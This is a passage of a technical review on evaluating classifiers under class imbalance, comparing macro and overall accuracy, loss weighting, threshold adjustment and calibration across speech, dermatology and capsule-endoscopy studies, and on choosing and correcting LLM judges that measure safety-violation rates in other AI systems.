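| All classes | 9,959 | 8,257 |

Because the classes were so uneven, the organisers made unweighted average recall (macro accuracy) the primary measure and overall accuracy the secondary one. A classifier that always answers "neutral" scores 65.1% on overall accuracy and 20% on macro accuracy.

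The organisers' baseline was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Without balancing, it scored 65.6% on overall accuracy and 28.9% on macro accuracy. It got only about 40 more answers right than the constant rule. When the organisers balanced the training data with SMOTE, which creates extra examples of rare classes by interpolating between real ones, macro accuracy rose to 38.2% and overall accuracy fell to 39.2%. They also standardised the acoustic features in the balanced version to offset the schools' different room acoustics, so balancing may not explain the whole change.

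The organisers also tested a second baseline, hidden Markov models, with one model for each emotion. Each model estimates how likely a recording is given its emotion. The organisers treated the emotions as equally common, so this method already follows the macro rule and balancing would change nothing. Three versions scored between 35.2% and 35.9% on macro accuracy, but their overall accuracies ranged from 34.7% to 50.8%.

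Rosenberg's *Classifying skewed data* (2012) compared importance weighting with the sampling methods that others had tried on the same tasks. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's contribution to the error by a chosen weight. If the weight is 1/n_k, the total weighted error is K times one minus macro accuracy, so training directly optimises the competition's measure. Unlike sampling, this doesn't discard real examples or invent new ones.

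*Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Ensembles, Unscaled Multi-Crop Evaluation and Loss Weighting* (Gessert, Sentker and colleagues, 2018), by the Hamburg team behind DAISYLab's skin-lesion entries, compared weighting with sampling on about 10,000 training images. The team trained the same network, Densenet121, in several ways and scored each version by five-fold cross-validation, keeping images of one lesion in the same fold. Loss weighting multiplied each class's error by the inverse of its frequency, so a dermatofibroma counted 58 times as much as a mole. The sampling method, balanced batches, showed the network the rare classes more often.

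| Training method | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy | Mean AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.976 |
| Loss weighting | 0.823 | 0.795 | 0.967 |
| Balanced batches | 0.797 | 0.789 | 0.965 |

AUC is the chance that a random item from a class gets a higher score for that class than a random item from outside it. It doesn't depend on the decision threshold, so it is a rough measure of how well the network separates the classes. Loss weighting raised macro accuracy by 3.8 points and lowered overall accuracy by 6 points, while AUC fell slightly. The weighted network predicted rare lesions more readily but was probably no better at distinguishing them from other lesions.

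The macro figures are also biased slightly upward, because Gessert and colleagues checked each network every five epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the best macro accuracy on the same images they used to report it. They noticed that the best and last versions differed a lot in macro accuracy but much less in overall accuracy or AUC, and suspected that the small classes were the cause.

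For the 2019 contest, Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2019), in *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data*, used class weights of (N/N_i)^k, where N is the number of training images, N_i is the number in class i, and k sets the strength of the balancing. They found that k = 1 worked best, as theory predicts for macro accuracy. Focal loss, which gives more weight to hard-to-classify examples, did not improve results further.

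However, weighting doesn't always help. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021) describes another system for the 2019 task, which combined five networks and reached a macro accuracy of 0.634, almost the same as the winner's 0.636. Several of its architectures gained nothing from a weighted loss. Menon and colleagues describe a likely reason. If a large network fits every training example perfectly, its training error is zero whatever weight each example has. Their alternative adds an offset for each class inside the loss, which forces the network to leave a wider margin around rare classes.

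### One trained model with two headline figures

The clearest evidence that the decision rule matters comes from Gosztolya and Busa-Fekete. They trained a support vector machine on the same children's speech data, then changed only the rule that turns its probabilities into labels. For comparison, they retrained it after downsampling, which discards examples of the common classes until all classes are the same size. These are the results on the 8,257 test recordings.

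| Method | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest probability | 64.5% | 33.3% |
| Probability divided by class share | 42.1% | 42.2% |
| Probabilities recalibrated to maximise macro accuracy | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Retrained on downsampled data | 35.9% | 37.8% |

Dividing by the class shares changed overall accuracy by 22 points and macro accuracy by 9, with no retraining. Someone who saw only the two overall accuracies, 64.5% and 42.1%, would probably think they came from two systems of very different quality. A gap between two published systems may likewise reflect the rule each developer used to choose labels, and readers can't tell from the headline accuracy alone whether it does. It is fairer to set both systems' decision rules for the same average before comparing them.

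The confusion matrices show that recalibration lowered recall on neutral speech from 87% to 39%, while raising it from 41% to 62% on anger and from under 1% to 19% on the "rest" class. The classifier got about 2,590 fewer answers right on neutral speech and 660 more on the other four classes, or about four lost for each one gained. Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious each kind of error is.

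Recalibration searched over ten parameters but beat simple division by only 0.2 points of macro accuracy. Each method's macro accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the difference is no real evidence that the search helped. Downsampling did worse than both methods on both averages, probably because it threw away most of the training data.

The loss of data was more serious on a second dataset, which had 828 snoring sounds in four classes. The rarest class had 23 training examples, so downsampling left only 92. Macro accuracy fell from 53.9% to 45.9% and overall accuracy from 69.6% to 55.1%. Recalibration raised macro accuracy to 55.8%, but the rarest class had just 16 test examples, so a single one changes macro accuracy by 1.6 points.

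Menon and colleagues tested the same idea on images. They took trained networks and subtracted the logarithm of each class's share from its score, which is equivalent to dividing the class's probability by its share. They compared this with retraining under their adjusted loss. In the first two datasets below, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The figures are macro accuracies in percent.

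| Dataset | No adjustment | Adjusted after training | Retrained with adjusted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 72.8 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 38.4 | 41.8 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet-LT | 46.9 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| iNaturalist | 61.3 | 66.0 | 66.4 |

Adjusting the finished network gave 61% to 94% of the gain from retraining. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the decision rule, although the network seems to learn something extra from retraining in some cases.

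Some models can only be adjusted after training. TabPFN-2.5, a network for tabular data, predicts from labelled examples supplied as input without updating its weights, so a developer can't re-weight its loss. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested it on 11 two-class datasets in which the rare class made up 5% to 30% of the supplied examples. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to the rare class's share raised average macro accuracy from 0.710 to 0.793 and the average recall of the worse class from 0.446 to 0.729. Downsampling did nearly as well, with a macro accuracy of 0.779, but repeating the rare examples lowered it to 0.621.

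Changing the threshold can't help if the model hasn't learned to tell the classes apart. On numerai28.6, one of the 11 datasets, macro accuracy stayed near chance, at 0.500 before the change and 0.504 after it.

### Calibration as a condition for adjusting the rule

Dividing a classifier's probabilities by the class shares works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. A badly calibrated model can still have high overall accuracy, because that depends only on which probability is largest, while the macro rule uses the actual values.

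For example, suppose an item's true probabilities for A, B and C are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The ratios of probability to class frequency are 1.00, 0.63 and 2.50, so the best label for macro accuracy is C. An overconfident model might instead report 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. Choosing the most probable label gives A with either set of probabilities. But the model's ratios are 1.10, 0.06 and 0.25, so choosing the highest ratio would wrongly give A instead of C.

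Menon and colleagues warn that neural networks are often poorly calibrated and may need correcting first. One method is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. The best setting of an equivalent scaling factor raised macro accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT from 77.4% to 80.9%, but added less than half a point on the other three datasets. Gosztolya and Busa-Fekete note that rare classes are a particular problem, because there is little data for estimating their probabilities and dividing by a tiny share magnifies any mistake.

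TabPFN's probabilities seem to have been good enough, because the threshold with the best macro accuracy was close to the rare class's share. McDowell and colleagues instead interpret their calibration curves as showing a bias towards the common class when the supplied examples are uneven, but they measured those curves on balanced test sets. A model whose probabilities were perfect when the rare class made up 10% of cases would also look biased against that class on a test set where it made up 50%.

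Balancing the training data makes a classifier's probabilities less well calibrated for the original class mix. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* compared logistic regression models trained with no correction, undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, using simulations and a case study on diagnosing ovarian cancer. All three corrections made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class, and none raised the AUC. They made the recalls of the two classes more equal, but moving the decision threshold instead gave similar results.

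*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured how resampling harms calibration in tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. It used expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and how often the event occurs. The error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with random oversampling and 0.186 with random undersampling. Weighting the classes in the loss raised it only to 0.058. One recalibration step after training corrected the miscalibration, but SMOTE plus recalibration lowered the AUC by 0.038, of which 0.011 came from holding back 30% of the training data for recalibration. Recalibration should also undo much of the effect on the predicted labels, since choosing the class with the largest calibrated probability again maximizes overall accuracy.

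A developer should balance the training or adjust the rule, but not do both in full. Suppose an item has probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 under the original mix. Dividing these by the class shares gives 1.08, 0.25 and 0.50, so even the macro rule labels the item A. A model trained on balanced classes would give probabilities of about 0.59, 0.14 and 0.27, and would also choose A. Dividing those by the class shares again gives 0.66, 1.71 and 13.7, which changes the label to C even though the item is 97% likely to be an A. Menon and colleagues also warn against combining their adjusted loss with a full adjustment afterwards.

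### Boosting a rare class too far

A boost that is right for macro accuracy can be too strong for other measures. The clearest example comes from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel. Patel and Jha (2026), in *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy*, wanted to find diseases that appear in fewer than 1% of frames, and judged their decision rules partly by macro F1. Macro F1 also gives each class equal weight, but false alarms lower it much more than they lower macro accuracy.

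The F1 of class k is 2TP_k/(L_k + n_k), where TP_k is the number of frames correctly labelled k, L_k is the number labelled k in total and n_k is the number truly in the class. Adding one more frame with probability P_k to the class changes its F1 by about:

(2/(L_k + n_k)) × (P_k − F1_k/2)

The first factor is the credit for a correct answer. If the classifier labels about as many frames k as there really are, the credit is 1/n_k, as under macro accuracy. If false alarms greatly outnumber real cases, L_k is much larger than n_k and the credit stops growing as the class gets rarer. The credits in the table are for a classifier that finds half of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other frames. They are relative to the credit for a class that contains every frame.

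| Share of frames in the class | Precision | Credit under macro accuracy | Credit under macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.85 | 10 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1,000 | 174 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 10,000 | 197 |

Patel and Jha conclude that the best rule for macro F1 stops increasing the boost once a class is too rare for the classifier to detect precisely, and that dividing by class shares boosts such classes too far. They assume that recall and the false alarm rate stay fixed, but a real rule could also become stricter as the class gets rarer. Their conclusion also applies only to macro F1. Under macro accuracy the full boost is still correct, because 10,000 false alarms among a million normal frames lower the normal class's recall by only 1 point.

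Two rules for changing a classifier's labels were tested on two datasets, without retraining the network. Kvasir-Capsule has 47,238 labelled frames from 43 videos, and its three rarest classes each make up 0.34% to 1.06% of frames. GALAR has 80 videos, and its four rarest classes each make up 0.0004% to 0.17%. The first rule changes a frame's label only if that should raise macro F1. The second also uses the rest of the patient's video, because a possible lesion in one frame is more convincing if many other frames from the same patient also seem to show one. The results are for an average of three networks.

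| Dataset and rule | Macro accuracy | Macro F1 | Recall, rarest classes | Precision, rarest classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kvasir-Capsule, largest probability | 0.260 | 0.238 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| Kvasir-Capsule, adjusted by class share | 0.289 | 0.255 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
| Kvasir-Capsule, macro F1 rule | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| Kvasir-Capsule, macro F1 rule plus video | 0.347 | 0.302 | 0.101 | 0.022 |
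| GALAR, largest probability | 0.201 | 0.195 | 0.022 | 0.085 |
| GALAR, adjusted by class share | 0.201 | 0.195 | 0.022 | 0.085 |
| GALAR, macro F1 rule | 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| GALAR, macro F1 rule plus video | 0.209 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

The two rows for GALAR are identical because Patel and Jha used validation data to choose how strongly to adjust by class share, and the best strength for macro F1 was zero. It was also zero for single networks on both datasets.

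On GALAR, the full method raised recall on the rarest classes by 4 points over a baseline that averages each frame's scores with its neighbours', with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 6.7 points when resampling whole videos. It still missed 94% of the rare frames. Precision fell by about 4 points, though the interval includes zero. Compared with choosing the largest probability, recall rose from 7.6% to 15.6% on erythema (reddened tissue) and fell by one to two points on four more common types of lesion, including polyps. On Kvasir-Capsule, no gain was statistically clear, because a given rare disease appeared in only about seven of the 25 test videos in each fold.

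The rule they ran also isn't quite the best one for macro F1. For the rarest third of classes, it optimises a version of F1 that treats recall as four times as important as precision, so some of the extra recall comes from that choice. The video evidence gives the classifier new information as well as a new rule. It helped more on Kvasir-Capsule than on GALAR, where most videos contain most of the classes and so give little information about which disease a particular patient has.

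The F1 formula also gives the best threshold for a single class. Adding an item raises F1 only if P_k is greater than F1_k/2, so with calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half of the best achievable F1. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) reports a close match. On a widely used credit-card fraud dataset, a random forest (a type of tree ensemble) had an F1 of 0.861 at the default threshold of 0.5. Half of that is 0.43, and the threshold chosen by tuning averaged 0.42. This small shift changed F1 by only −0.002.

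On 45 other two-class tasks, 30 of them synthetic, the same type of model gained an average of 0.101 from threshold tuning, more than any of the other three types. Musayev expected worse-calibrated models to gain more, but the correlation between calibration error and gain was only −0.09. This makes sense because even a perfectly calibrated model needs a threshold below 0.5 if its best F1 is well below 1.

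The gain was largest, at 0.120, with 15 to 40 negatives for every positive, and fell to 0.045 when the ratio exceeded 100 to 1. Musayev attributes the drop to the validation data having too few positives to locate the best threshold reliably.

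## Simulation: choosing a classifier that measures other AI systems

AI developers use classifiers to measure other AI systems. They give the same prompts to several systems, have a classifier label each response (as breaking a safety rule or not, for example), and compare the share of responses it flags for each system. Developers call such a classifier a judge. It is usually a large language model, because paying people to label every response would cost too much. To choose between judges, developers score them on a golden set, a sample of responses that people have already labelled.

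In work at Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that the score should be macro accuracy because of how a judge's errors affect a comparison. Their argument doesn't depend on rare classes mattering more or on an uncertain class mix.

### How a judge shrinks differences

Let x be the true share of a system's responses that are violations. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is its recall on violations. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then:

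y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × x

If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, FPR cancels when we subtract one flagged share from the other:

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx

A judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 flags 17% of responses from a system with a 10% violation rate and 24% from one with a 20% rate, so the measured difference is 7 percentage points when the true difference is 10.

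Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's J. With two classes, macro accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, or (J + 1)/2, so J and macro accuracy always rank judges in the same order. J is also scikit-learn's adjusted macro score. Overall accuracy doesn't determine the shrinkage, because it also depends on the golden set's class mix. F1 depends on the mix too, and it leaves out the acceptable responses that the judge correctly passes.

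### Two safety judges

Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 are violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations found, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| F1 on violations | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| Macro F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 |
| Macro accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 |
| J | 0.614 | 0.491 |

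B scores higher than A on every metric except macro accuracy and J. The majority baseline, 0.917, is higher than either judge's overall accuracy. If two systems have true violation rates of 5% and 10%, A shows a difference of 3.1 points between them and B shows 2.5. Collot and colleagues therefore consider A the right choice.

The answer may change if a company acts on each flag, by blocking the response or sending it to a reviewer. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is the better choice only if a missed violation is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Macro accuracy weights a missed violation about 11 times (917/83) as heavily as a false alarm. A company that considered it only 3 times as bad would choose A by following macro accuracy, although B would be better.

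The break-even ratio also depends on how common violations are in live traffic. If they make up 0.5% of it and each judge's recalls stay the same, A raises about 72 extra false alarms for each extra violation it catches.

Some violations are also much worse than others. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares smaller safety judges with a large reference judge and notes that a judge can rank systems correctly while marking severe cases as minor. The smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" label to 44% of the cases that the reference judge rated critical or high. Two of the larger ones did so for about 10%, and the reference judge disagreed with itself on 4% when rerun. The study recommends choosing judges by this critical-miss rate rather than by how well they rank systems.

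### A larger J can still be a weaker measurement

Even for comparing systems, J is only part of the answer. Each flagged share comes from a sample of responses, so a developer can detect a difference only if it is large compared with its standard error. A judge that flags more responses, up to half of them, also gives noisier shares. To detect a small difference between two systems, the number of responses needed is proportional to:

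y(1 − y)/J²

Judges A and B need the same number of responses when about 7% of responses are violations. When violations are rarer, B needs up to 12% fewer responses than A. When half of the responses are violations, B needs 38% more. At the golden set's violation rate of 8.3%, the two judges need nearly the same number, even though A's macro accuracy is clearly higher.

The other example from Collot and colleagues is less favourable to their argument. In a set of 200 positives and 800 negatives, one judge finds 50 positives and raises 20 false alarms, while a second finds 40 and raises none. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better, since its macro accuracy is 0.61 and the second's is 0.60. But at this class mix the second judge needs about 25% fewer responses to detect a small difference, because it has no false alarms adding noise. It keeps its advantage until positives make up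 about 60% of responses.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different task, testing whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit. It proves that whether a judge improves on a small set of human labels depends on the judge's TPR and FPR and on the failure rate, not only on TPR − FPR.

The case for J is stronger when responses are easy to collect. With enough responses, the noise almost disappears, and any judge better than chance will rank the systems correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. In practice those rates vary somewhat between systems, and a judge with a larger J preserves more of the true difference, so the variation is less likely to hide it.

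### The simulation

Collot and colleagues compared four scores in 100,000 simulated scenarios. In each, they drew true violation rates between 1% and 50% for five AI systems, and a TPR and an FPR between 0 and 1 for each of three candidate judges. Every judge then labelled responses from all five systems. A judge's ranking accuracy is the share of the ten pairs of systems that it put in the right order.

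The judges also labelled a simulated golden set, and for each score, Collot and colleagues picked the judge with the highest value. They recorded how often this judge also had the best ranking accuracy, and how much ranking accuracy was lost on average.

| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macro accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
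| Macro F1 | 70.7% | about 0.05 |
| Overall accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | about 0.09 |

(The two approximate losses follow from the appendix, which puts the reduction from using macro accuracy instead of macro F1 or F1 at around 33–65%.)

Picking a judge at random would succeed a third of the time. A loss of 0.033 means one extra pair in the wrong order for every three scenarios, and choosing by overall accuracy gives about two. The loss is probably more informative than the success rate, which depends on how the simulation breaks ties. Two judges must often tie for best, because with ten pairs ranking accuracy can take only 11 values.

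Overall accuracy is the score most affected by how rare violations are in the golden set. The loss from choosing a classifier by overall accuracy more than doubled when violations made up 0.5–5% of the golden set instead of 30–70%, making it the worst of the four scores at the lower range. The loss from macro accuracy rose only slightly.

The winner was the same at every golden set size from 25 to 51,000 responses. All four scores improved up to about 1,000 to 2,000 labels and then levelled off. At large sizes, the loss from macro accuracy was less than half the loss from overall accuracy.

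However, the paper is inconsistent. The main text gives 200 responses per system and a golden set of 800, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. The main text also says that using overall accuracy or F1 adds roughly 30–50% to the ranking error, but the reported errors of 0.033 and 0.067 differ by a factor of two. In the headline results, macro accuracy leads F1 by 13.5 points and overall accuracy by 7.7. When Collot and colleagues varied the number of responses per system, it led F1 by only 2 to 5 points and overall accuracy by more than 10. A golden set with a different class mix could explain this difference. Macro accuracy ranks first in every version, so its lead within the simulation seems solid, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

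The choice of judges is a bigger problem. Drawing TPR and FPR evenly between 0 and 1 makes half of the judges worse than chance, and seven in eight scenarios include at least one such judge. These judges tend to rank systems backwards, but they can still have high overall accuracy if they flag very little. With 5% violations, a judge with a TPR of 0.05 and an FPR of 0.10 scores 0.86, while a far better one with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 scores 0.71. Some of the benefit of macro accuracy in the simulation must come from avoiding judges that few developers would consider.

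Real candidates can be much better than most of the simulated judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, which gives a J of 0.84. Only about 1.3% of the simulated judges would have a J that high.

Real candidates' scores are also likely to be closer together, so the golden set's size matters more than the simulation suggests. Even with 1,000 labelled responses, judge A's lead of 0.123 over judge B in J is only about 1.7 standard errors if we treat their answers as independent.

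### When the judge's errors differ between systems

The formula for Δy works only if the judge has the same TPR and FPR on every system. If judge A compared systems with 5% and 10% violations, and its FPR were 3.2 percentage points higher on the safer system's responses, it would flag the same share of responses from both systems.

Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation, because language models tend to favour text from related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the effect with 9,312 judgments by four families of open-weight models. After they controlled for response quality, every family favoured its own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Their judges chose the better of two responses, but a similar bias in yes-or-no labels would make TPR and FPR differ between systems.

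A classifier's error rates may also vary with the prompt given to the model it measures. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) used six kinds of prompt to ask six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims in their responses. Across all 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 and a macro accuracy of 0.93, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, that variation isn't statistically significant (p = 0.105).

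Crayton's second test is more convincing because it uses 300 matched cases, each pairing one model with one question. Based on the scorer's labels, a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral follow-up. Based on a reference rater's labels, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). If its error rates had been equal under both prompts, it would have slightly understated the effect. The reference rater was another language model, though, so the test doesn't show how far either rater is from human judgment.

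Crayton recommends labelling the same cases under both conditions and checking the difference directly. A high macro accuracy or F1 on pooled data cannot replace that check.

### Correcting the measured share

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one:

x = (y − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. It corrects judge A's flagged share from 17.6% back to 5%. The correction subtracts the same number from every system's flagged share and divides by the same J, so it restores the size of the differences between systems but can't change their order. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula also requires a judge that is better than chance.

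Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the golden set. They simulated a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw score overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

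People could instead use the same number of labels directly on a sample of the system's responses, without a judge. The formula from Lee and colleagues implies that a judge with equal recall on both classes and unlimited responses to label gives a more precise estimate than direct labelling only if its macro accuracy is above about 0.85 when half of the responses are positive, and above about 0.96 when 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to improve on direct labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a different benchmark.

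Safety judges A and B fall far short of this standard. At a violation rate of 5%, an estimate from either would have about seven times the variance of one from direct labelling. A judge may still save work if one golden set is used for many systems, but the judge's error rates must then be the same on all of them.

Fiedler (2026) tested that condition in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions with known answers. The differences below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

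| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw | Corrected, one shared golden set | Corrected, separate labels (PPI++) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

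In biology, both judges scored the weaker model well above the stronger one, and the shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the systems. Family preference doesn't explain the result, because the Gemma judge also scored the Gemma model too low.

The maths result with the Gemma judge is more surprising, because its J is nearly the same on both models. Equal J doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between systems, though. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on one system, and 0.7 and 0.1 on another. J is 0.6 and macro accuracy is 0.8 on both. If half of each system's responses are positive, the judge flags 60% of the first system's responses and 40% of the other's, even though the true rates are equal. A developer should therefore compare TPR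 and FPR separately across systems.

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels on a system's own responses and refines the estimate with the judge's labels on the remaining responses, giving the judge less weight when it is poor. It did best in Fiedler's tests, but in biology it overstated the difference about threefold, and most of its intervals missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with its uncertainty, and weakening the claim if J is low or differs between systems.

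In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of numeric agreement between judge and human scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is likely because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias can look like a real effect. Arawjo's toolkit, evalstats, includes corrected versions of nine common tests.

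A correction also requires both error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure, and nobody had measured its false-positive rate. If it never raised false alarms, a flagged share of 10% would mean about half the conversations had failed. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so the true failure rate can't be calculated from its output.

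### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the shrinkage depends on which classes differ between the systems. Suppose classifier X from the A, B, C example judges two systems, and one gives more B responses and correspondingly fewer As. X labels 50% of Bs as B but also 3.9% of As, so the measured difference in B's share is 0.46 times the true one. If the extra responses are Cs in place of As, the measured difference in C's share is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 times the true one. If they are Cs in place of Bs, it is 0.15 times the true one.

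There are six such factors for three classes, and their average is 0.325, which is X's adjusted macro accuracy. The two are equal for any number of classes. Macro accuracy therefore ranks judges by their average shrinkage, counting every swap between two classes equally. A developer who mainly wants to detect serious violations replacing harmless responses should instead compare judges on the factor for that swap.

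Collot and colleagues warn against relying on macro accuracy when a task has many rare classes, because classes with few or unreliable labels can influence it too much and make it volatile. They suggest that developers may prefer a version with different weights. Their simulation covers only two classes, so it gives no evidence about tasks with many rare classes.

With more classes, the correction is the same calculation that recovered a new class mix from Y's predictions, and it needs enough labelled examples of each class. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades from strong reject to strong accept and uses the middle grades too often. It gave an average of 312 papers a weak accept, but the true number was 250. Correcting with 200 labelled papers brought the average to 265, but the corrected count varied about five times as much between runs as the raw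 count. When some classes are rare, Lee and colleagues suggest merging them or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring grades.

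## Surveys and published results: what papers report

The calculations so far assume that the reader knows which average a paper reports. Many papers don't make this clear, and few give a reason for the choice.

### How competition organisers justify their metric

The most direct evidence comes from Opitz, who read 42 papers from five years of SemEval in which organisers describe a classification task and its results. He recorded whether each paper gives a formula for its metric and how it justifies that choice of metric.

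- Ten of the 42 (23.8%) give a formula.
- Five give what he considers a sensible argument for the metric. (He prints this as 10.9%, but 5 of 42 is 11.9%, which also makes the three shares for arguments add up to 100%.)
- Six (14.3%) give a weak argument, typically that the classes are uneven.
- The other 31 (73.8%) give no argument or a stock phrase such as "As is standard".

Opitz found that macro F1 was the most common metric, but he often couldn't tell which version the organisers had used. He also found a "balanced accuracy" given without a formula, and suggested that it may equal macro recall, as it does in scikit-learn.

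The survey covers one event series in one field, and Opitz relied on his own judgment of which arguments were sensible. A missing formula may also matter less in a competition than elsewhere, since organisers usually give entrants a scoring program, and a metric can be right even if nobody argues for it. But organisers have more reason than most researchers to explain their metric, because it decides who wins. Three-quarters of them offered no real argument, which suggests that failing to justify the choice of metric is widespread. Opitz says a quick look at papers from other fields turned up the same lack of clarity, but he did not count them.

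### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys cover more papers but mostly record which metrics appear, not how researchers averaged them. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to extract the metrics from 2,610 papers at three conferences. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% of papers with two-class classifiers reported the area under the ROC curve and 33.6% reported accuracy. Reporting varied by field, with the area under the precision-recall curve appearing in 27.7% of papers at CHIL, 8.7% at ICML (a general machine-learning conference) and 2.9% at FAccT (a conference on fairness and accountability). The language model's instructions listed "accuracy" as a single item, so the survey can't show how many papers reported macro-averaged accuracy.

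*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) reviewed papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Accuracy was the most frequently reported metric in the classification papers, ahead of F1. More than half of the papers reported no uncertainty. Among the classification papers that did report it, only 12% gave confidence intervals, so probably fewer than one in sixteen of all the classification papers gave them. Missing uncertainty estimates are a particular problem for macro scores, which can depend on a few items from rare classes.

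*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) looked at 101 papers that try to recognise emotions in DEAP, a dataset of brain and body signals. Only 38 reported F1 or other measures, such as precision and recall, that would reveal a problem with uneven classes. Only eight gave a working link to code or a model, and most of those links led to too little material to repeat the experiments, so a reader usually couldn't recompute the missing average. Of 21 papers with tables of earlier results, 13 left out at least three published models that had done better.

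*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) sets out a plan for auditing how articles published from 2022 to 2025 report averages, but states that nobody has carried out the audit. For each article, a coder would record whether the average is micro, macro, weighted or not reported, along with the test set's class distribution, the decision threshold and the method for any interval. Until someone does the audit, there is no good estimate of how often papers outside SemEval fail to name their average.

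### One name for several calculations

Even papers that name their average can mislead, because the same name can refer to different calculations. The table shows the results of five of these calculations for classifiers X and Y.

| Calculation | X | Y | Names in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all items correct | 0.899 | 0.839 | Accuracy, micro F1, weighted accuracy (speech) |
| Mean of the class recalls | 0.550 | 0.767 | Macro accuracy, balanced accuracy, weighted accuracy (some image papers) |
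| Mean of the one-class-against-the-rest accuracies | 0.933 | 0.893 | Macro accuracy |
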